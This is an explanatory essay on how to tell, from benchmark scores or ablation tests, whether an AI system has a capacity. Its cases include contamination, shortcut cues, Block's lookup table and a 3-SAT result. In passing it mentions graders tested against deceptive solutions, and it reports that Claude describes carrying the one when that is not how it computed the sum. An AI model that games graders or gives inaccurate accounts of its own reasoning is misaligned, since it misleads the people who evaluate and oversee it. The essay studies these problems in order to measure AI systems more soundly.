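# Ablation tests versus behavioural benchmarks as evidence for capacities in AI systems

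## What is a capacity, and what do benchmarks and ablations measure?

AI researchers have two main ways to test whether a system has some ability. In a behavioural benchmark, they give the system a fixed set of tasks and score only its outputs. In an ablation test, they disable part of the system and see which abilities it loses and which it keeps. A benchmark works on any system that can answer questions, but an ablation requires access to the system's internals, so most published ablations concern small models and narrow tasks. People use both to support the same kind of claim, for example that a system can reason, follow a story or write software.

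In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on a new coding test, the highest of seven models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes the test, which consists of 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for real open-source projects. For each request, the model has to find its way around a large, unfamiliar codebase and make the change. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution alters 471 lines. The result raises the question of whether Claude Opus 5.5 can code or has only learned to pass tests of this sort.

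For about eighteen months, the standard coding test was SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as 500 problems from 12 Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected working code. The problems and their solutions had also appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too.

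A bad check makes a model look worse than it is, while a leaked answer makes it look better. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, warns that a score may also reflect pattern matching rather than capability, and wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail. Pigott's test keeps 76 of the 100 tasks private and, for nearly half of them, checks the grader against deliberately lazy or deceptive solutions. Precautions like these make it less likely that such faults distort the 67.3% score, but they don't settle what it would mean for the model to be able to code.

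### Capacities and occasions

A capacity is a stable ability that would show up across varied tasks and conditions, beyond the items on one test. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "capability" and compares it to fragility. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. On this account, "the model can code" is a claim about what the model would do with programming problems, most of which nobody will ever give it.

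The comparison also suggests how to measure a capacity. To find out how fragile a glass is, one applies more and more force and notes when it breaks. Voudouris and colleagues write the general case as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer. The symbol π stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and θ for whatever features of the system affect it. For arithmetic, π might include how many steps a problem has and how many digits are in each number. The experimenter chooses these features in advance, then varies π while holding the system constant. The measurement is the curve that shows how the chance of success changes with π.

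Some features of a situation make a task harder, and others make the system more or less inclined to attempt it. Voudouris and colleagues use "capability" for what varies with difficulty and "propensity" for the rest. For example, a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still have the capability to write one.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance. Noam Chomsky, who drew the distinction in 1965, used competence for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance for what the speaker does on some occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to AI in *Agentic Large Language Models*, arguing that neither passing nor failing one test settles whether a system has a capacity. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other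 people's beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A language model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

Unequal test conditions also make comparisons between people and machines unreliable. Human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while the model gets only the question. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that such comparisons should respect the difference between competence and performance. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that ignoring this difference can lead people either to read human qualities into a machine's output too easily or to dismiss an ability because the machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way.

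This distinction can be abused, because anyone who favours a model can attribute its every failure to performance rather than a missing capacity. That explanation is credible only if they can identify the obstacle and show that the model succeeds once it is removed.

It can also be unclear whether a capacity belongs to the model alone or to the model and the software around it. Claude Opus 5.5 took Pigott's test inside a harness, the software that feeds a model its prompts and carries out its commands, and a different harness might have produced a different score. Voudouris and colleagues use their glass example here too. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, and researchers should know whether they are measuring the glass or the glass in its box.

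### What the score averages over

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset represents a task or set of abilities, and the metric summarises successes and failures as a single number. The practice began with computer buyers, who in the 1960s ran the same sample jobs on different vendors' machines to decide which to purchase. A single number is good enough for that purpose.

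Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% is an average over 87 projects, 11 programming languages, five runs of each of the 100 tasks, and the separate criteria within each task, with partial credit allowed. Two models with very different abilities could reach such a score, one by doing two-thirds of the tasks perfectly and the rest not at all, the other by getting every task two-thirds right. Pigott's results rule out the first possibility, because on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit on all five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 can therefore have been flawless on every run for at most 20 tasks, and most of its score must come from partial credit or from tasks where only some of its runs succeeded.

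The choice of tasks matters as much as the averaging. Pigott picked the final 100 because they were difficult for current models. The same model would have scored higher on easier tasks without any change in its ability to code, so 67.3% does not measure how much of coding it can do.

Voudouris and colleagues mock this kind of number with an analogy. Suppose nobody has invented the thermometer, so you dip eight makeshift indicators into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and your own hand. Five of them react, and you report that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The figure does go up when the tea gets hotter, so it has some value, but it depends on which indicators you happened to have, and you can't use it to predict how a ninth would react.

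Suppose an arithmetic test has equal numbers of problems at each length from one step to eight. A system that solves every problem of up to five steps and none longer scores 62.5%, as does a system that gets 62.5% right at every length. Someone with a six-step problem can't tell from the average that the first system would fail and the second would have a 62.5% chance of solving it.

This is a strong objection to reading an average as a measurement, but a weaker one to using averages for ranking, which Voudouris and colleagues accept as useful for engineering. Their own alternative also requires scales of difficulty that, as they admit, have yet to be developed. One can count steps and digits in arithmetic, but there is no agreed scale of difficulty for changes to a large program, so the curve they want for coding cannot yet be plotted.

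They insist, though, that measuring a capacity does not require examining the system's internals. A disposition must have a cause within the thing that has it, but one can measure the force needed to break a glass without knowing any chemistry. In an ablation test, researchers look for the cause directly, so understanding the test requires some knowledge of what is inside a language model.

### The parts of a language model

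A language model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It does this with two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights are set during training and roughly represent what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. The activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text.

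The calculation passes through a series of layers, often several dozen. For every token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs from the first layer to the last. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, so that a pronoun, for instance, can pick up information from the name it refers to. Feed-forward blocks work on each token separately and transform what is already there. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then in the usual design, leaving out some rescaling,

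x′ = x + (the sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (the output of the feed-forward block)

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

Because each part only adds its contribution to a running total, an experimenter can ablate one head by replacing its output with zeros, and the rest of the calculation still runs. Later layers receive a stream with one term missing, and the model still produces text. The experiment tests whether that text is any good.

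### Taking a part away

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal or destruction of tissue. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, note that researchers have used it for more than two hundred years to learn what parts of the brain do. Early experimenters looked at the general effects of the damage. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* credits the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz with a more specific design in 1902. He trained cats to escape from a puzzle box, removed part of the cortex, and tested how the removal affected that one learned response. In much of the later work on language models, researchers similarly choose a specific ability, remove a specific part of the model, and test the ability before and after.

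Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, introduced the term "ablation" to computing in a tutorial on speech-recognition systems published in 1975. These systems combined several modules, each with its own kind of knowledge. Although engineers had designed every module, they could not say how much each one contributed. Newell proposed removing a module and seeing how performance changed, provided the system could still work, if less well, without it. If the program crashes, the experimenter learns only that it needs the module to run, not what the module contributed. When removing a component would crash the program, researchers sometimes replace a sophisticated component with a crude one.

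Neural networks, which include language models, meet Newell's condition unusually well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites work from the 1980s showing that the performance of neural networks tends to decline gradually as damage increases, a property called graceful degradation.

Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for a different experiment, in which engineers retrain a new design without one of its parts and report how much worse it does, usually to show that the part was worth including. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with setting weights to zero in a network that has already been trained. Researchers have done both to DETR, a model that finds and labels objects in photographs. When its designers trained it without any of the blocks in its encoder, the stack of layers that processes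 the image first, its detection score fell by 3.9 percentage points. Hütten and colleagues instead zeroed a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention heads in the finished model. A measure of how well it places boxes around objects fell by 39 points, from about 70, and a measure of how well it labels them fell by 29, from about 85.

The drops are not directly comparable, since the two teams removed different things and used different measures. The order of importance is more informative. Based on the designers' results, Hütten and colleagues had expected the encoder to be the least sensitive of the parts they compared, but it was the most sensitive. One likely reason is that layers trained without an encoder can learn to do its work, while layers that have finished training can no longer adjust. Retraining shows whether a model of that general design could do without the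 part. To test whether this particular model has some capacity, researchers have to remove the part from the trained model, because retraining produces a different model.

Brain researchers assume that if damage to a region impairs a behaviour, the region helps produce that behaviour, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) applies the same inference to neural networks. Suppose someone disables a few attention heads in a model that writes good programs. The model stops writing working code but translates French as well as before, and disabling as many heads elsewhere has no such effect. This might suggest that those heads support coding, and that coding in this model is a real ability with its own machinery. Inferring an ability from a benchmark requires no claim about machinery. Unless a model has found a shortcut that satisfies the graders, one that handles most of a hundred varied requests for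 code changes would presumably handle most of the next hundred, so we can say that it is able to code.

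## How can a system pass a test without the capacity the test is named for?

Many different procedures can give the same answers to any finite list of questions. A pupil who writes 56 next to 7 × 8 may have calculated the answer, remembered it from the times table or copied it from a neighbour. To find out which, a teacher has to change something, for example by asking for 7 × 18 or moving the pupil to a separate desk.

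### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an extreme example of this, based on the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who write out every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and store them in a machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour ends. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would.

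The machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge types by looking up what its programmers wrote, and Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, though that processing need not resemble ours. If we met Martians who wrote good journal articles using a quite different psychology, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking up what somebody else wrote, rule intelligence out.

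Block grants that his machine can reliably hold an hour's conversation, but he denies that this ability amounts to intelligence. Since no question within the hour would make the machine fail, the example gives no reason to expect that a system with good answers to everything we could ask will fail on the next question. It bears on whether words like "intelligent" mean anything beyond reliable performance, and philosophers disagree about that. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

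A lookup table that could pass the Turing test would have to be enormous. Block supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test needs about a hundred of them, which makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful estimate. He allowed the judge 500 characters a turn, mostly spent on the 10,000 most common words, and got about 10^367 possible messages for a single turn. Over fifty exchanges, the table would need more than 10^17,000 entries. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked how long a test such a machine could pass given the physical limits on storing and sending information. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015)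 puts the limit at a few seconds.

Block anticipated the objection and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply about a definition, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what a real system's good answers are evidence of. Shieber (2006) distinguishes logical from statistical proof. Passing the test can't logically prove that the system isn't a lookup table, but given weak assumptions about what can physically exist, it makes a table so unlikely that the difference between the two kinds of proof has no practical importance.

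If a table can't be producing the answers, something more compact must be. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports that several critics of the philosopher John Searle have argued that, to explain how a program of feasible size could hold such a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. McDermott goes further and defends the table itself. He argues that someone might produce it by mechanically "optimising" a program that models a mind, and that it's then hard to see why the optimised version should lose whatever intelligence the original had.

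A system could pass a benchmark by looking up stored answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and a table with 500 rows fits on any phone. Table size rules this out only when the possible questions far outnumber anything the system could have stored and the tester draws from all of them.

A real system can pass a test without storing everything or understanding everything. Block describes a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. When told "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind when the person thought of their father. It fooled people in short conversations even though it stored very little and understood nothing.

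### Shortcut cues

A test can also supply an unplanned cue. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the best-known case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Clever Hans was a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed at the same kind of arithmetic if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping.

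Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did the same for a language model. Each item in the test they used has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, called warrants, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In an earlier competition, all but one of the systems had scored 60% or less. BERT, which Google released in 2018, reached 77% on the best of twenty training runs, three points below the average for untrained people.

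Niven and Kao found this hard to believe, because BERT had no source for the necessary facts about monopolies and web redirects. So they trained and tested it on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. That left no argument to comprehend, yet BERT's best score was still 71%.

The wording of the warrants was giving the answers away. Across the whole dataset, the word "not" appears in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and in 61% of those it marks the right one. Someone who always picked the warrant with "not" in it, and guessed on the rest, could expect to score

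0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

That is better than chance but well below 77%, and the same rule scores only about 52% on the test portion alone, so BERT must have combined many weak cues. Niven and Kao found other cues in common words such as "is" and "do" and in pairs such as "will not".

Niven and Kao removed these cues by adding a mirror image of every item. If the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant that was wrong becomes right, so each word appears in right warrants exactly as often as in wrong ones. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the score expected from guessing. They conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems correct for the models they trained, but it leaves open whether BERT could have learned it, since a model could fit the 1,210 training examples just as well by using the cues as by understanding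 the arguments.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, the standard test for this task, but they suspected that models were relying on a shortcut, the overlap in wording between the two sentences. To check, they wrote 30,000 new pairs from templates. Judging by overlap gives the right answer for half of these pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

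| Suspected shortcut: answer "yes" if the second sentence is... | Pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
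| a complete clause or phrase in the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would have scored 50% in every cell. BERT got every pair wrong when two nouns changed places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". The sentences are a little tricky for people too, and online workers averaged 76%. But the workers were about equally accurate on both halves, so the overlap rule doesn't explain their mistakes.

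MNLI contained 2,158 training examples that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it, so BERT could do well in training without learning anything better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the same templates as their own test, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six cells. To check whether the improvement carried over to new sentence types, they left some types out of the extra training and tested BERT on those. On sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", accuracy rose from 22% to 98%. On passive sentences where the right answer is "yes", it fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the extra training had included many passives where the answer was "no". BERT had learned something general in the first case and a new shortcut in the second, and the perfect score on the original test did not show the difference.

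*BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), by McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen, reports the results of training BERT on MNLI a hundred times. The hundred copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but between 0% and 66% on sentence pairs in which the nouns swap places. This is more awkward than the 2019 result for anyone who wants to infer a capacity from a score, because models with the same design, the same training data and nearly the same score had very different abilities.

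These results are out of date as descriptions of particular models. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that larger pretrained models coped better with tests of this kind, mainly because they could generalise from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. Current chatbots have no trouble when the doctor and the lawyer swap places. The method has lasted. A tester thinks of a rule that would earn the score without the ability, then writes items on which the rule and the ability give different answers, though this only catches rules that somebody has thought of.

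### Test items in the training data

A model whose training data included the test questions may not need a cue at all. This is called contamination, and it is one of the reasons OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Mitchell says it seems to happen rather often, and distinguishes it from what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. In approximate retrieval, the question was not in the training data, but the model pieces together an answer from similar ones. Searching the training data for exact copies would catch only the most obvious contamination, and outsiders usually can't search that data.

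Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a test by writing new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write more than a thousand new problems and matched them to the old ones on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often humans solved them. Without this matching, a lower score might only mean that the new problems were harder. In the published version of the study, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to lose more, which points to memory as part of the cause. The leading models of the time lost very little.

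Contamination can inflate a score without accounting for most of it. A model that drops from 80% to 72% on fresh problems still solves most of them, so memorisation alone doesn't explain its score. Fresh problems stop being new once someone publishes them, which is why Pigott kept most of his coding tasks private.

Altering old items takes less work than writing new ones, and it can show that a system depends on familiar material even where no test item has leaked. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps are identical. GPT-4 seems to have been partly decoding and partly guessing what people usually write, and both would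 have raised its score on a test made only of ordinary sentences.

### A patchwork of partial rules

Sometimes a system passes a test by combining many rules that each apply to only some of the problems, rather than by relying on a single cue or a stored answer. Arithmetic is the best-studied case. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how several language models, including Llama 3, answer short arithmetic problems. It identified a small set of important neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward blocks, most of which responded to simple numerical patterns. Given 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the result lies between 150 and 180, and another because one of the numbers falls in a certain range. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model produces the right answer, 158, because that answer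 gets the largest combined boost. The paper calls this a bag of heuristics. Switching off the neurons for one pattern made the model worse mainly on the problems to which that pattern applied.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the answer. Another handles the last digits, and part of it acts like a lookup table entry saying that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines "somewhere in the low nineties" with "ends in 5" to get 95. If you ask Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, carrying the one. The model also uses the same last-digit entry when nobody has asked for a sum, for example when it predicts the year of a journal volume from its number.

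Using a lookup table doesn't settle whether a model like this can add, since people who add on paper also rely on a memorised table of single-digit sums. The school method works for numbers of any length because carrying lets people reuse the same small table for each column.

As described, Claude's two paths don't extend equally well to longer numbers. Once the last digit is known, the estimate has to fall within 5 of the true sum to pick out the right answer. That allows an error of about 5% for 36 + 59, but less than one part in a billion for two ten-digit numbers, which is close to exact calculation. Unless the model has another way to handle the middle digits, its accuracy should fall as the numbers get longer.

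Storing answers also stops working as the numbers get longer. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, few enough for a model with billions of weights to cover with memory and overlapping rules, but there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers.

A system with only such a patchwork can arguably add short numbers, and by more than memory, but it lacks addition in the sense in which a careful ten-year-old with a pencil has it. Both would get the same mark on a test of two-digit sums, but a curve of the kind Voudouris and colleagues recommend, plotting accuracy against the length of the numbers, would separate them. The tester should also decide beforehand whether the model may write out its working, because a model that writes down each column and carries is using a different procedure and may well succeed where it would fail by answering directly.

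### Matching people without working like them

People also use test results to argue that a system works the way a human mind does. Binz and colleagues (2025) presented their model Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. They built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions that people made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts people's choices very well. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a model trained to reproduce human choices will naturally do so, whatever goes on inside it. LAPITHS, their framework for assessing such claims, includes getting similar results from systems that nobody proposes as models of the mind.

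They used a well-known experiment called the two-step task. A player chooses between two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On arrival the player chooses between two aliens, either of whom may hand over treasure, and the aliens' generosity drifts slowly as the game goes on. The measure of a model is its average negative log-likelihood:

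−(1/T) Σ ln p(aₜ | xₜ)

Here T is the number of choices, aₜ is the choice the person made at point t, and xₜ is the information the model had at that point. Lower scores are better, and tossing a coin scores ln 2, or about 0.693. Centaur scored 0.51. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose models a file of information about the task, without training them on human choices, and these models scored from 0.54 (Llama 4 Maverick) to 0.58 (DeepSeek-R1). A standard psychological model of the task scored 0.61. A model that gave every choice the person made a probability of about 60% would score 0.51, and one that gave each about 58% would score 0.54.

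The comparison is weaker than it looks. Centaur's probabilities come straight from the model, whereas Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the others by asking each question 150 times, and they warn against comparing the two directly. A bigger problem is that the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure in each round, which no human player knew. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current round's payoffs, the scores rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the score for coin-tossing. Their result shows that a system can come close to Centaur's score by using information no human player had, so we can't infer a human-like process from the score alone. It doesn't show that an ordinary model can predict people's choices from a description of the game.

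Their brain-imaging demonstration is flawed and useful in similar ways. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's internal activations predict activity in people's brains. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern across regions correlated with real human scans at 0.93, though the absolute levels were well off. But the instructions included an example of such a pattern, and if the same regions tend to be active throughout the task, a model could do well by repeating the example with small changes. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a high correlation of this sort is easy to get.

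All this counts against the claim that Centaur thinks as people do, but not against the claim that it can predict their choices, which it plainly can. As Block's Martians illustrate, a system may have a capacity and exercise it quite differently from us.

### Altered analogies

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-3 beat people on three tests of analogy and came close on a fourth. In one kind of item, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the test-taker has to say what *pqrs* should change to. Most people say *pqrt*. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis wrote variants that should make no difference to anyone who grasps the idea. Some gave a new alphabet with a few letters out of order, and others replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models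 they tried did substantially worse. The same thing mostly happened when they altered the number puzzles and story analogies from the original study.

Mitchell's result suggests that the models' skill depended on the ordinary alphabet, which is very common in their training data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the altered problems also require counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which language models did badly for unrelated reasons, and that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it could write and run code to do the counting. This reply properly distinguishes competence from performance, but it also changed what was being tested from a model to a model with a programming tool. Whoever is right about GPT-4, Mitchell's result still shows that only the altered problems could distinguish an ability to draw analogies from an ability to draw them in a familiar alphabet.

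Accuracy on one fixed set of items is therefore weak evidence of how far an ability reaches, and it can overstate or understate that ability. Mitchell's group also gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. This time they asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. When the models did, they stated it about 70% of the time, and their other rules were wrong or relied on incidental features. For instance, the models received the colours as code numbers, and some of their rules depended on the size of those numbers. When the models worked from images instead, they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions.

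Asking a model for its rule is an easy improvement on counting right answers, but the stated rule is another output. Mitchell's group found that the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, and takes this as evidence that the rules reflect how the models reached their answers. This check isn't decisive, because a model can state a rule that fits its answer without having used it. Claude's explanation that it carried the one fits its answer of 95, but researchers who traced the calculation found no carrying.

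## When is behaviour good evidence of a capacity?

Niven and Kao changed the questions in a test of BERT and found from its answers that it couldn't follow an argument. Mitchell did much the same with GPT-3's analogies. Better questions were enough to correct a misleading result from earlier ones, without looking inside the model.

To say that a system has a capacity is to say what it would do across varied tasks and conditions, so the most direct check is to put it in some of those conditions and watch. People judge one another this way. A driving examiner passes candidates without any theory of their brains, and most of the people she passes can drive on roads she never tested them on. Evidence about internal mechanisms also depends on behaviour. Researchers who find a mechanism in a driver's brain learn nothing about driving ability from it unless they already know that it accompanies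 good driving, and even in an ablation test somebody has to score the system's outputs.

How much a right answer is worth depends on how likely it would have been without the capacity. The weight of the evidence is the ratio

P(right answer | capacity) / P(right answer | shortcut)

On Niven and Kao's original test, untrained people averaged 80% and BERT scored 71% using the cues alone, so one right answer favours comprehension over cue-reading by only 0.80/0.71, or about 1.13 to 1. Ten right answers in a row favour it by about 3 to 1. On the mirrored version, the cues alone would give a score of 50%. If people still score 80%, ten right answers in a row favour comprehension by about 110 to 1. A tester can therefore get much better evidence from the same number of questions by choosing ones on which more mundane explanations predict failure.

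### Problems nobody had solved

One mundane explanation for a correct answer is that the model had seen it before. Even someone who writes new questions can never be quite sure that the training data contained nothing similar. But if nobody had solved the problem before, the model could not have memorised a solution.

The 3-SAT problem asks whether any assignment of values to n true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but the exponent still grew in proportion to n, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was true of every method. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent,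 o(n), becomes negligible beside n as n grows. If the exponent were √n, to take a made-up case, a problem with 10,000 variables would need about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. The algorithm also counts how many assignments work, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result also has a formal proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI independently reported a similar result from one of its models at about the same time.

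This rules out several explanations of the kind that discredited earlier test scores. The model can't have recalled the algorithm, because nobody had one, and much published work assumed the opposite. It can't have relied on the wording of answer options, because it wasn't given any. A lenient or faulty marker can't explain the success, because Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. Blind luck can't explain it either. Block put the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at 10^15, and 14 million tokens could hold perhaps half a million such sentences. A model writing sensible sentences at random would almost certainly miss any particular one that a proof needed.

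The result doesn't rule out that the model pieced its algorithm together from known techniques. The paper cites 92 earlier works, and the nearly simultaneous reports from two companies may mean that the necessary ideas were already available. But mathematicians also work from known techniques. If combining them settles a question that specialists had left open, the model has done mathematics, even if it only recombined what it had read.

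Breadth is a more serious gap. One success doesn't give a success rate, which someone with a different open problem needs to know. A proof in Lean also shows that a result is correct but not how the model reached it. Anthropic describes more of the process for an earlier result, a new lower bound that came out of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. A staff member who is not a mathematician told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude that each worked on part of the job. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros.

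So the process included a great deal of trial and error, with a computer to catch the errors. That is compatible with a real capacity for mathematics, a large part of which is the ability to discard bad ideas. But Anthropic demonstrated this capacity in a model with tools, helpers and a budget of 31 million output tokens, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from the model answering in one go. These results also don't show what the model's layers compute when it produces a good idea.

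### Long tasks

Success on long tasks also makes it unlikely that the system is relying on a patchwork of rules that happen to cover the question asked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures performance on such tasks with the 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced this measure, timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks. A model's horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This comes close to what Voudouris and colleagues ask for, since the tester holds the model constant, increases the difficulty and notes where the model starts to fail.

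In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements, adding tasks expected to take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the original results the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Imagine that a long task has 200 steps, that every step has to go right, and that no mistake can be repaired. To finish half of such tasks, a model would need to get each step right with probability

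0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.997

Real tasks leave more room for error, because a programmer who sees a test fail can fix the code. A model could then succeed with less reliable steps, but only if it noticed and fixed its mistakes. Either way, a few rules that left many cases uncovered would be a poor explanation of its success. But a model can memorise a long leaked solution as well as a short one, so the tasks still have to be new to it.

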